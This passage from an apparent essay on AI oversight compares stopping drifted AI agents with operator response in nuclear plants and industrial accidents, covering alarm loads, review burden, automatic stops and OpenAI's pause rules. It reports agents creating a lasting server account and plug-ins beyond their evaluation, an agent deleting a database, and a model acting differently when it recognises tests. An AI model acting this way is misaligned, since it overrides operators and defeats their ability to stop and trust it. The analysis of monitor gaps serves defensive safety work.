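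Rate limits help most when there are many agents. In the example above, a thousand drifted agents together take one irreversible action per second, and one in ten of those actions does harm. If the agents shared a limit of one irreversible action per minute, the average time to the first harm would rise from 10 seconds to 10 minutes. The other 99% of their actions, which are reversible, would still run at full speed.

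Backups reduce the share of actions that are irreversible. With hourly backups kept for 30 days, an agent that deletes a database at 10:40 destroys the 40 minutes of changes since the last backup, and staff can restore everything else for about a month. If the company can tolerate losing up to an hour of changes, H for a deletion grows from zero to weeks. This holds only if the backups actually restore and the agent's credentials can't delete them too, so operators need to test both.

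Restoring a backup does not undo all the harm from a deletion. A hospital that restores its records after six hours has still treated patients without them for six hours, so H may be minutes even though the data is safe. A backup also doesn't help once a stranger has read a password or a medical history. To prevent that harm, the operator has to withhold access to the data, hold any message that would disclose it until a check is complete, or delay the message long enough for someone to stop it.

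## From alarm to effective stop

In most of the examples so far, a person has had 10 minutes to stop a drifted agent. In that time, they have to notice the alarm, work out what it means, decide whether to stop the agent and carry out the stop, and the stop has to take effect. The minutes in this table are invented, but they show how these steps add up.

| Part of R | What happens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
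| Noticing | A responder sees the alarm and opens it | 3 |
| Diagnosing | The responder reads the agent's record and judges whether the alarm is real | 12 |
| Deciding | Someone with the authority to stop the agent agrees to do so | 5 |
| Acting | The responder finds the right run and halts it | 2 |
| Taking effect | Scheduled jobs end and the agent's passwords stop working | 8 |

A faster stop button would save at most 2 of these 30 minutes.

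Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, divides the time in much the same way. Its 2024 guide for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems*, allows time for operators to detect a fault, diagnose it, plan and act, and then time for the safety system to bring the plant to a safe state. The operators have to finish early enough to leave the safety system the time it needs.

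### Noticing the alarm

Operators can miss an alarm because too many others are sounding. Process plants have worked on this problem for decades. Their limits on alarms come mainly from ISA-18.2, an American standard, and EEMUA 191, a guide whose fourth edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). The figures below are from IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), chemical engineering guidance that draws on ISA-18.2 and the third edition of EEMUA 191.

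| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Sub-optimal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per 10 minutes | About 1 | About 2 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | Up to 20 | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Up to 2.5% | More than 2.5% |

An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage, for example more than 10 in 10 minutes. It ends when the rate drops below 5 in 10 minutes. These limits are for large plants with a central control room. Other limits are looser. In an article hosted by the equipment maker Emerson, the target is 1 to 2 alarms per 10 minutes, and action is required only above 3.

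The target of one alarm per 10 minutes is based on an estimate that an operator needs about 10 minutes to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the reading recover, so it leaves no slack. If alarms arrive at random, one every 20 minutes on average, and each takes exactly 10 minutes to handle, the average wait before the operator starts on an alarm is 5 minutes. With one every 12 minutes the average wait is 25 minutes, and with one every 10 minutes the queue grows without limit. If 11 alarms arrive together, the last one waits 100 minutes.

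Real alarm floods are much larger. Offshore Engineer's *Cause for alarm* reports that several hundred alarms in the first ten minutes after an upset are quite common, and that operators then acknowledge alarms without looking at them. D has ended because the alarm has sounded, but nobody has begun to respond.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response, and that operators should have enough time to carry it out before the situation gets worse. If an alert about an agent reads only "unusual behaviour", it doesn't meet this standard, because the responder has to spend time working out both what happened and what to do.

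### How soon to rely on a person

Nuclear regulators have the most developed rules on how quickly people can be expected to diagnose a fault. ONR expects safety systems to start automatically for fast-acting faults, typically those that need a response in less than 30 minutes. For about 30 minutes after control room staff learn that the safety system is needed, the plant's safety should not depend on anything they do.

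Suppose a crew can diagnose a fault in 20 minutes and correct it in 5. ONR's method still counts their action as starting at minute 30 and finishing at minute 35. If the plant needs the correction by minute 32, the designer has to automate it, although the crew would probably have finished at minute 25.

ONR's 30-minute rule is based on the idea that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are under stress, facing many alarms and not yet sure what is happening. ONR acknowledges that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The rule has exceptions. A crane driver who sees a load swing may get credit for a much faster response, because they are already at the controls, the signal is clear and the right action is always to stop.

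The western European regulators' association instead starts the 30 minutes at the initiating event, which for an agent would mean the onset of drift. International Atomic Energy Agency guidance suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant. The 60-minute figure may be the better comparison when the responder has to find another team that controls the affected system.

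The United States has no general 30-minute rule of this kind. In 1995, an advisory committee to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, advised against settling the question with an industry standard on response times, because its technical basis was not available for review. The standard's current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), gives methods for calculating and validating the time each action needs.

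Written estimates need validation because they can leave out the difficult cases. NRC's *Crediting of Operator Actions in Place of Automatic Actions* (1997) describes a plant's estimate that operators would have 11.3 minutes to switch its emergency cooling to another water supply after a small leak. The plant's simulator could not reproduce the failure of a key valve, the case with the least time to spare, and the plant's analysis left out possible operator mistakes. The NRC found the evidence inadequate. A company's measurement of R has the same gap if it comes only from drills where the responder opens the right log and the stop button works.

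### How often people get it wrong

A response can also fail because the responder reaches the wrong conclusion. In 1982, when the NRC was deciding how urgently to set time limits for operators, it assumed the following failure rates, which appear in NRC's *Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*:

| Who or what responds | Assumed failures |
|---|---|
| Automatic controls | 1 in 10,000 demands |
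| Trained operators, in the stressful early period | 1 in 100 |
| Trained operators, later | 1 in 1,000 |

These are rough assumptions for ranking a problem, and the NRC called the uncertainties very large. HSE is more cautious about alarms in chemical plants. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm and the operator's response to it can normally count for at most a tenfold reduction in risk, which assumes they fail at least one time in ten. To claim more, a company has to manage the whole arrangement, including the operator, as a safety system. HSE's figure covers the sensor and the alarm as well as the person, so its assumed failure rate should be higher than the NRC's.

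The *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (NUREG/CR-1278), from Sandia National Laboratories, is the standard US reference on the subject. It estimates a lower chance of a failed diagnosis when people have more time. The time left after an alarm therefore affects how well people respond as well as whether they can finish. If an alarm leaves enough time in 95% of drifted runs and the responder makes the right call in 90% of those runs, the company prevents the harm in about 86% of drifted runs.

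The nuclear figures are for trained crews who follow rehearsed procedures in a plant they know well. An engineer woken at night to read an unfamiliar agent's transcript would probably do worse.

### The hardest cases and the least practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation makes this problem worse. As Li and colleagues summarise her argument, automation leaves operators the hardest exceptions while giving them fewer opportunities to practise. Designers automate what they know how to automate, so people keep only the cases that nobody could write a rule for, and they lose the routine work that would have prepared them for those cases.

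Software engineers are moving from writing code to reviewing it. Li and colleagues cite Google's statement that AI generates 75% of its new code, which engineers then approve. Engineers who write less code get less practice, but they still have to recognise the rare change that serves the wrong goal. If a monitor clears the obvious cases automatically, the cases left for engineers will be harder to judge.

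This argument means that companies have to provide practice deliberately, not that they should automate less. The European nuclear rules require crews to practice early actions regularly in a full-scale simulator. A company that runs agents could do something similar by slipping recorded examples of drift into its reviewers' queue. The examples would also show how often reviewers miss drift, which the company can't learn from ordinary cases if nobody knows the right answer.

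### The review burden

Even skilled reviewers can have too much to review. Suppose a company's agents run 1,000,000 sessions a day, of which 10 have drifted. The monitor catches all 10 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

- Real flags: 10
- False flags: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of flags that are real: 10/1,010, or about 1%
- Review time at 10 minutes per flag: 10,100 minutes, or about 168 hours a day

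That is the full working time of 21 people on 8-hour shifts, or 7 reviewers on duty around the clock. Each reviewer would receive one flag every 10 minutes, which is the process industry's target rate, and would have no time to spare, so a burst of flags would leave a lasting backlog. If a website changed its login page and 1,000 agents responded by retrying in a way that looked suspicious, the reviewers would need about 24 hours to clear those flags alone, and a flag for real goal drift could be anywhere in the queue.

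The false alarm rate determines nearly all of this work.

| Clean sessions flagged | Flags a day | Share that are real | Review hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,010 | 0.1% | 1,668 |
| 0.1% | 1,010 | 1% | 168 |
| 0.01% | 110 | 9% | 18 |
| 0.001% | 20 | 50% | 3.3 |

When few flags are real, reviewers may also stop trusting them. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that operators who receive too many irrelevant alarms stop believing them and get used to ignoring them. A reviewer who has dismissed 99 flags in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be false, and may read it less carefully.

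Companies can reduce reviewers' workload by having a second automatic stage examine each flag first. If that stage discards 95% of the false flags and keeps 9 of the 10 real ones, reviewers receive 59 flags a day instead of 1,010, and the work falls to about 10 hours. However, they miss one real case a day, and the second stage adds to the delay before a person can respond.

OpenAI's layered monitoring of its internal models is a system of this type, and its activation probes run on every token the models generate. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The document doesn't include how many false flags reach OpenAI's staff, so it is hard to judge how much review work remains.

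### OpenAI's 30-minute rules

The same document, published on 18 August 2026 after the Hugging Face intrusion, sets time limits for the response. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

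The monitoring is required for reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a more capable model, it covers every use that involves tools.

The most useful feature of the pause rule is that, when responders are unsure, the people who want to continue have to show that there isn't a problem. In many organisations, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to interrupt expensive work. Under the pause rule, a diagnosis that drags on leads to a pause instead of further delay.

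The rule is also weaker than it may look. The first 30 minutes are a goal, and they start only when the monitor surfaces the activity, so any time the agent spends drifting unnoticed is added to them. The agent can keep working while responders investigate, although they may end the run sooner.

Under ONR's rule, automatic systems keep a nuclear reactor safe for 30 minutes so that operators have time to think, whereas OpenAI's rule gives responders 30 minutes during which the suspect activity may continue. To give its responders the same protection, OpenAI would have to pause the activity before investigating.

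How much this matters depends on the time to harm. Suppose harm is equally likely to occur in any minute, with an average wait of h minutes. H then has an exponential distribution, and if the alert and the decision each take their full 30 minutes, the pause comes soon enough with probability

$$P(H > 60) = e^{-60/h}.$$

The table compares this with a pause at minute 30, when the alert goes out, and an automatic stop at minute 1. All three times are measured from when the monitor surfaces the activity, and each case assumes that the stop takes effect immediately.

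| Average time to harm | Stop after 60 minutes | Stop after 30 minutes | Stop after 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 96% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 2.8 hours | 70% | 84% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 37% | 61% | 98% |
| 10 minutes | 0.2% | 5% | 90% |
| 1 minute | Almost never | Almost never | 37% |

The 2.8-hour row describes the single drifted agent from the earlier example. The 60-minute response comes soon enough in 95% of cases only if the average time to harm is at least 19.5 hours.

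Any delay before the monitor flags the drift lowers these figures. With an average time to harm of one hour, an 18-minute delay reduces the chance of a timely stop from 37% to 27%. But responders will often need less than the full hour to stop the agent. As in the earlier calculation, assuming a constant risk also overstates the danger in the first few minutes if the agent has to gain access to something before it can do damage.

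### Automatic stops

The table strongly supports stopping automatically. In its 1997 notice, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission repeated its similar guidance that "operator action cannot be a substitute for automatic safety limit protection".

OpenAI is also working toward fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues, which *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives as the end goal. Its technical report on the same incident describes work on a system that would end an evaluation if the people it paged did not respond within a short time, so a missed page would not let the run continue.

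OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announces a monitor for Astra-class models that automatically stops potentially unauthorised activity. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may then be asked to review the action before the task continues, while a task running through the API simply stops. Users know what they asked for, so they may diagnose drift faster than a stranger could. But they also want the task finished, and may approve actions they don't understand, as some Codex users did.

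The main argument against automatic stops is that many are unnecessary. OpenAI warns that its monitor may stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. Long runs are more likely to be stopped by mistake because each step could trigger a false alarm. A monitor that averages one false alarm per 10,000 steps will interrupt about 2% of clean runs of 200 steps and 18% of clean runs of 2,000 steps.

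The low failure rate that the NRC assumed for automatic controls measures how often a control fails to act when needed. It excludes unnecessary activations, so it does not resolve this objection. Reactor controls also respond to measurements such as pressure and water level, which are much easier to interpret than an agent's intentions.

In the million-session example, a company could handle its 1,010 daily flags in three ways.

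| Arrangement | When a drifted agent stops | What the 1,000 false flags cost |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews, then stops the agent | After the queue and a 10-minute review | 167 hours of review |
| The system pauses the agent, then a person reviews | Within seconds | 167 hours of review, and at least as many hours of paused work |
| The system ends the session without review | Within seconds | 1,000 sessions lost |

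Pausing an agent as soon as an alarm is raised removes the time spent noticing, diagnosing and deciding from R. A backlog of alarms then delays legitimate work instead of leaving drifted agents running. Most companies could probably tolerate these delays, since only one clean session in 1,000 is affected, provided that a pause is harmless.

### When stopping does damage

Pausing an agent can cause harm. ONR's crane driver can stop at any time because a stationary crane is safe, and an agent that only reads documents is similarly safe to pause. But an agent halted while moving customer accounts between two databases could leave half of them in each, and one halted after switching off a backup system could leave it off.

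Whether to stop on an uncertain alarm depends on the costs. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, L the loss if a real one goes unanswered, and C the damage that a needless stop does. Stopping is better on average when

$$p\,L > (1 - p)\,C.$$

With p at 1%, as in the example, stopping is worthwhile if L is more than 99 times C. If unanswered drift would cost $100,000 and a needless stop costs $50 in lost time, the company should stop at once, because the expected loss is $1,000 from continuing and about $50 from stopping. If stopping would corrupt a database that would cost $20,000 to repair, the expected cost of stopping is $19,800, and the company should diagnose first. The formula ignores the damage that stopping might do even when the alarm is real.

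Designers can often avoid this choice by reducing C. If the agent moves each account as a single transaction, which either completes or leaves everything unchanged, an interruption cannot leave an account half moved. A system can also block new actions while letting the current one finish, if that action isn't the harmful one. These measures have to be ready before the alarm, since a responder with 5 minutes left cannot work out which of an agent's actions are safe to interrupt.

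### Making the stop effective

Once someone decides to stop an agent, they have to find it. If 1,000 copies are running the same task and a responder takes 20 seconds to locate and halt each one in turn, the last one stops after more than five and a half hours. OpenAI is therefore building tools that halt evaluations across the whole company by type of workload, agent or task. It is also specifying who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart, so that responders don't lose time looking for someone with the authority.

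Ending an agent's process does not end everything it started. In June 2026, agents in one OpenAI evaluation created a lasting user account on a shared server and installed plug-ins that could run commands there. Ending the evaluation would not have removed the account or the plug-ins. OpenAI later took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

The last part of R can therefore be the longest. Suppose an agent has scheduled a clean-up job for midnight, asked another agent to continue its work and obtained an access token that is valid for an hour and cannot be cancelled. An operator who halts the agent at 11:30 p.m. must also cancel the job and stop the second agent. Anyone or anything with a copy of the token can keep using it for up to an hour, unless the service that accepts the token can block it. The operator needs evidence from those other systems to confirm that the stop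 worked, because the halted agent's log would show no new activity even if the token were still in use.

A company could block a restart until someone has resolved the alarm, much as ONR expects designers to prevent operators from switching off a safety system while the signal that triggered it persists. A new agent that takes over the half-finished run may adopt the first agent's drift, as many models did in Menon and colleagues' trading tests, so the operator should restart from a point before the drift began.

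## Control-room accidents against the same clock

Most of the response times so far come from design rules, estimates or invented examples. Accident investigators have worked out, often to the minute, how long operators in real control rooms took to respond. In five well-documented accidents, the time to harm ranged from 79 seconds to about five hours, and people ran out of time in every one, for different reasons.

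H is easier to measure in an accident than after a successful stop, because the harm happened and someone recorded when. Investigators still have to choose an onset, and they can reasonably choose different ones.

### Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979

The second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, was running at 97% power when the pumps that fed water to its steam generators stopped. TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, which reprints the official account, puts the first pump failure at 36 seconds after 4:00 a.m. Within about 2 seconds, the safety system shut down the turbine and generator. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened as designed to release it. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open and cooling water kept escaping.

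The control room had an indicator light for this valve. According to the *Report Of The President's Commission*, by the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the light showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. The light measured the valve's input instead of its state, so it gave the same reading whether the valve was closed or stuck open.

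Other instruments gave better evidence. The pipe below the valve was hot, for example, but the operators were used to high readings there because of an earlier leak. Emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes in, but the operators cut the flow because a water-level reading made them think the system was too full. The Commission concluded that mistakes by the plant's staff turned a minor incident into a serious accident, and that poor training had left them unprepared.

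Staff stopped the leak 2 hours 22 minutes into the accident by closing a backup valve on the same pipe. By then, part of the core was no longer covered by water and the fuel was probably already failing. A legal filing with the NRC times the leak less precisely, from about 4:00 to about 6:00 a.m.

D and R are hard to separate here. Alarms sounded within seconds, but none of them identified the stuck valve. The 2 hours 22 minutes was nearly all response time if the first alarm ends D, but nearly all detection delay if D ends only when someone recognises the leak. The sum of D and R is the same either way, so the warning margin doesn't change.

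An agent's stop button can have the same defect as the valve light. A display that reads "stopped" as soon as the operator sends the command shows only that the command was sent, not whether the agent has stopped.

### Buncefield, 11 December 2005

Buncefield was a fuel depot north of London. *Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major accident hazards in Britain, describes how petrol began flowing into Tank 912 at 18:50 on 10 December. At 03:05 the next morning, the tank's gauge stuck, so the screen showed a constant level while petrol kept arriving at about 550 cubic metres an hour. The tank's three level alarms used the same gauge and did not sound, and the supervisors usually waited for the alarms.

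A separate switch, higher up, should have closed the valves automatically. It needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, but the supplier had not explained this, and the installers thought the padlock only prevented tampering. They left it off, which made the switch useless. Because the switch had already failed, the chance of losing both protections was the chance that the gauge would stick.

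The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board first calculated that the tank overflowed at about 05:20, while the regulators' later report gives 05:37. The later time fits the size of the spill better. At the recorded flow rates, which rose to about 890 cubic metres an hour by 06:00, a spill starting at 05:37 would have reached about 250 cubic metres by 06:01, close to the regulators' figure of just over 250. A spill starting at 05:20 would have reached about 400 cubic metres.

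A security camera recorded vapour at 05:38. Members of the public and waiting tanker drivers noticed the cloud and told staff, who pressed the fire alarm at 06:01. The alarm started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the vapour, causing the explosion. More than 40 people were injured, but nobody died. D was 2 hours 56 minutes.

Much earlier detection was possible in principle. At 550 cubic metres an hour, the petrol level should have risen by about 1.5% of the tank's capacity every 10 minutes. An alarm set to sound after 15 minutes without a rise would have sounded at 03:20, at least two hours before the overflow. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) reports that the gauging system could compare expected and actual changes in level, but that staff had apparently not set this up correctly for Tank 912. The British regulators say instead that such an alarm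 came with later versions of the system.

The supervisors would still have had trouble stopping the flow. Their screen showed a red emergency stop button, but nobody had connected it, and several supervisors didn't know this. To stop this pipeline, they had to telephone another terminal or use a call point on the neighbouring site, though two hours would have been more than enough time to telephone.

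### The North American blackout, 14 August 2003

FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, relied on software to alert its control room when a power line failed. The software stopped working at about 14:14, and the operators' screens did not show that it had. The Register (2004) calls this a "silent failure" and notes that the final report lists it as a direct cause of a blackout that cut off power to 50 million people.

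The first critical line failed at 15:05. Two more failed in the next 40 minutes, and the operators learned of trouble mainly from telephone calls. By about 15:45 they had realised that their computers were not updating. At 16:06 another line failed and set off a cascade that no operator could have stopped. H was about an hour from the first line failure, and roughly 20 minutes of it remained when the operators recognised the problem.

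An operator was already worried about low voltage at 13:13 and asked for support, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*. The Task Force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*, gives the voltage at one important substation as 98.5% of normal at 11:00, 97.3% after a generator stopped at 13:31, and 95.9% after the line failed at 15:05. FirstEnergy's operators described these readings as typical for a warm summer day.

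Working software would have reported the failed lines immediately, but the voltage alarms might not have added much warning. FirstEnergy had set them at 92%, while most of its neighbours treated 95% as the minimum for normal operation. At another substation, Harding, the voltage was still about 93% at 16:00, six minutes before the cascade began.

The usual remedy for a silent failure is a heartbeat, a test signal that the monitor sends at fixed intervals so that its absence reveals a fault. With a heartbeat every 10 minutes, FirstEnergy would have known by about 14:24 that its alarms had stopped, 41 minutes before the first critical line failed and more than an hour and a half before the cascade. A company that monitors agents needs something similar, because a dashboard with no alarms looks the same whether the agents are behaving well or the monitor has crashed.

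### Milford Haven, 24 July 1994

There were plenty of alarms at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. A morning storm disturbed the whole site, and staff shut down every unit except one. According to *Explosion et incendies*, a Belgian government summary by Direction risques chimiques, a low-level alarm in that unit led several valves to close. One of them stayed shut after the liquid level recovered, although the control room showed it as open. Several vessels then overfilled with liquid. The explosion came at 13:23, about five hours after the storm.

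HSE's investigators found that the unit's two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if they had split the alarms and spent only 10 seconds on each, reading them all would have taken 23 minutes, with no time to act on any. The alarm rate was hundreds of times what plants now aim for.

HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also criticises the control panel for giving no overview of the process, and the staff for trying to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. The second criticism is probably more important. The operators had to interpret conflicting instruments to find the closed valve, but to shut down the unit they only had to accept that they did not understand what it was doing, and they had hours to decide.

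### The Iberian blackout, 28 April 2025

On the day of the blackout in Spain and Portugal, before the power failed, the grid had two periods of oscillation between 12:03 and 12:22, in which power swung back and forth between regions. In *Iberian blackout* (2026), Bialek describes how the operators damped the swings by reconnecting ten high-voltage lines, cutting exports to France and switching off some reactors, which are devices that hold voltage down. These measures stopped the oscillations but pushed voltages up.

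Voltages were still within the permitted range at 12:32. The times below are from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which describes the final report of an expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

| Time | Seconds from onset | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | 0 | Voltages begin to rise at many points |
| 12:32:57 | 57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation |
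| 12:33:16 | 76 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | 77 to 78 | Wind and solar plants in several regions disconnect, with 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | 79 | Spain and Portugal start to lose step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding begins |
| 12:33:21 | 81 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | 84 | The last link to France disconnects |

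The collapse was self-reinforcing because many wind and solar plants helped to hold voltage down only in proportion to the power they were producing. When their output fell, voltage rose, which disconnected more plants.

Spain had equipment that could have helped. The ENTSO-E panel's press briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), notes that about 58% of the country's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Staff had to connect the rest by hand and did not have time. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain says such manual steps are too slow for events this fast. According to pv magazine, the operators also had no live display of the gap between the voltage support the grid needed and what generators were supplying.

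The automatic defence was fast enough but protected against a different threat. Load shedding disconnects customers when falling frequency shows that there is too little generation. According to Power Magazine, it worked as designed, but the defence plans were not equipped to stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Bialek adds that disconnecting customers pushed the voltage higher still. An automatic stop that ends an agent's session but not its scheduled jobs would have a similar weakness.

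Some thresholds were also too slow. The blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026) reproduces part of the final report on how European operators classify incidents. Under those rules, high voltage counts as a violation only after 30 seconds. The voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its nominal value for 16 seconds before it collapsed, so the incident is classified as a blackout with no high-voltage violation before it. These rules are for classifying incidents afterwards, but an alarm with the same 30-second delay would not have gone off either.

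### The five accidents compared

| Accident and onset | D | R | H | What failed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island: valve sticks just after 4:00 | Seconds to the first alarm, over 2 hours to recognition of the leak | Leak stopped 2 h 22 min into the accident | About 2 hours (start of fuel damage uncertain) | Evidence: the light showed the command |
| Buncefield: gauge sticks at 03:05 | 2 h 56 min | Never completed | 2 h 15 min or 2 h 32 min to overflow (estimates differ), 2 h 56 min to explosion | Evidence, and the switch behind it |
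| North America: first critical line fails at 15:05 | No alarm; about 40 min to recognition | Never completed | About 1 hour | The monitor itself |
| Milford Haven: storm disturbs the unit in the morning | Alarms hours before the explosion | Never completed | About 5 hours | Response: too many alarms, and no shutdown |
| Iberia: voltages rise from 12:32:00 | No single alarm; load shedding after 79 s | Never completed | 79 s | Time: manual controls too slow |

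Iberia was the only accident in which H was clearly too short for people to respond. In the other four, the operators had at least an hour, and responding faster would have achieved little until they accurately understood the state of the plant. This is some evidence that, for AI monitoring, spending on reliable instruments may do more good than spending on faster alarms, at least where harm takes an hour or more to develop.

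The Iberian figure depends heavily on which event counts as the onset. If the clock starts at the first oscillation, H is about 30 minutes instead of 79 seconds. The longer period better reflects what the operators could have done, because they could have kept more voltage control in reserve during that half hour. But the failure they would have been preparing for had not begun, and ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the blackout as the first of its kind.

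### A success, and the cases nobody investigates

FirstEnergy's region had avoided a similar collapse nine years earlier, in June 1994. Three generators near Cleveland were out of service for maintenance and voltages were falling, so the local company, a predecessor of FirstEnergy, deliberately cut power to some customers in the city. The Task Force mentions the episode only briefly, so we can't calculate D or R, but the warning margin must have been positive.

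The same response might have worked in 2003. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that investigators concluded FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area. In the mid-1990s, FirstEnergy's predecessor treated 95% of normal voltage as the minimum in ordinary operation, but by 2003 FirstEnergy accepted 90%.

We can't conclude from one success and five failures that control rooms usually fail, because calculating a success rate requires the total number of dangerous episodes, including those that ended without an accident. Suppose one protection system faces 1,000 dangerous episodes and stops 990 of them, while another faces 20 and stops 10. Someone who studies only accidents will find ten for each system, although the first works 99% of the time and the second only half the time.

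The Task Force mentions a transformer south of Cleveland that was severely overloaded on eleven days in the summer of 2002. Each time, its owner brought the system back to a secure state without cutting off any customers, but the overloads used up an estimated 30% of the transformer's remaining life. Eleven successes in a row are limited evidence of reliability, since a method that fails 20% of the time would produce such a run about 9% of the time. Successes like these rarely get much attention, and we know about them only because investigators were studying a later disaster in the same area.

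### Signs that look obvious afterwards

Investigators know which readings mattered because they work backwards from the harm, which the operators could not do. At Milford Haven, perhaps a handful of the last 275 alarms pointed to the cause, and an investigator has time to pick them out. In Ohio, operators who had seen similar readings on many warm days had good reason to think little of the falling voltage that now looks ominous. If voltage fell that far on 40 days a year and a collapse followed once in 25 years, the reading would be a false warning 999 times out of 1,000.

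The Iberian grid also looked normal on the morning of its blackout. ENTSO-E's expert panel report, *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), describes that morning's wind and solar output as usual for a spring day. A generator in Andalusia was out of service, and the Spanish operator checked that morning and concluded that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. Judging that decision fairly, though it looks poor now, would require knowing how often operators made the same decision safely.

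A good test of a proposed alarm is to count how often it would have sounded on ordinary days. Buncefield's operators do badly on this test. The gauge on Tank 912 had stuck 14 times in just over three months, so an alarm for a stuck gauge would have sounded about once a week. Harmless pauses in filling would have added some false alarms, but a control room could surely have managed that number. The repeated sticking was itself a warning, because the tank was still in use and nobody had found the cause.

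The same test applies to AI incidents. Once we know that an agent deleted a database, a sentence in its reasoning may look like a confession. Before concluding that a monitor should have caught it, we should check whether similar sentences appear in harmless runs. Likewise, we can't judge Knight Capital's staff for overlooking 97 e-mails without knowing how many such messages arrived on a normal morning.

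### How far the analogy with AI holds

Control-room monitoring closely resembles AI monitoring in several ways. Operators can't see inside a reactor or a tank, just as people overseeing an AI agent can't directly see its goal, so both rely on signals that may be noisy or misleading. Both also have limited attention, and harm may occur before they understand the problem.

The main difference is that plants obey known physics. At 03:05, Tank 912 had room for about 1,400 more cubic metres of petrol and was filling at 550 cubic metres an hour, so an engineer who knew the true level could have predicted an overflow in about two and a half hours. No comparable equation gives the time until a drifted agent deletes something, so an operator has to estimate H from past runs or limit what the agent can do.

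Operators can also use physics to check one instrument against another. If petrol is flowing in and none is flowing out, the level has to rise, so a constant reading must be wrong. An agent, however, can change its goal without changing anything else a monitor can measure, at least for a while.

Plant engineers can also usually list the faults they are looking for. A valve can stick open, closed or partway, and a designer can work out the signs of each. But the number of goals an agent might adopt has no obvious limit. That makes it hard to tune a detector such as CUSUM, which needs some description of how a drifted agent behaves.

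After an accident, investigators can often take a valve apart and establish that it stuck, but there is no agreed way to measure what goal an agent was pursuing, even with a complete record. Two investigators could read the same transcript and disagree about whether the agent drifted or made a mistake, which would make any detection rate based on their labels uncertain too.

The agent's behaviour may also change because someone is watching. A valve sticks whether or not an inspector is in the room, so engineers can test it repeatedly and expect the results to hold in service. Test results may not hold in service for an agent that recognises tests, as Santos-Grueiro's model did. Companies should therefore not apply failure rates from the nuclear or chemical industries to agents.

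However, the contrast with physics is weaker than it used to be. Bialek notes that software-controlled electronics are replacing heavy spinning generators on power grids, and that engineers do not fully understand some of the resulting oscillations. The causes of many early disconnections in Spain are still unknown, partly because operators had little information about small generators such as rooftop solar panels. A modern grid has no goals, but it is a better model for a company's agents than a fuel tank is.

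Response times are easier to test with agents than with plants. A company can replay an agent's recorded run, or start many copies from the same point in a sandbox, and time the monitor in each run, whereas nobody can repeatedly blow up a depot to time its operators. The company could then count successes as well as failures. The results would hold in real use only if the agents behaved the same way there.

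### Accidents with no failed part

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has a more basic objection to fault-based thinking. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that many accidents come from interactions between components that all work as specified. One example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. The sensors in its legs probably produced a brief signal as the legs unfolded, which was normal for those sensors. The software, also working as specified, took the signal to mean that the craft had landed and shut down the engines while the craft was still well above the ground.

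If no component fails, it isn't clear when the clock should start. A monitor that checks each part against its specification would also find nothing wrong. Leveson therefore treats safety as a control problem, in which designers identify the conditions the whole system must maintain and ask what could stop it from doing so.

The Iberian blackout supports much of this. The steps that damped the oscillations were correct for that problem but raised the voltage, and the load shedding that followed worked as designed. ENTSO-E found no single root cause. The example is imperfect, though, because some parts of the system fell short of their requirements. Power Magazine reports that some generators disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed and that several large conventional plants often supplied too little voltage control.

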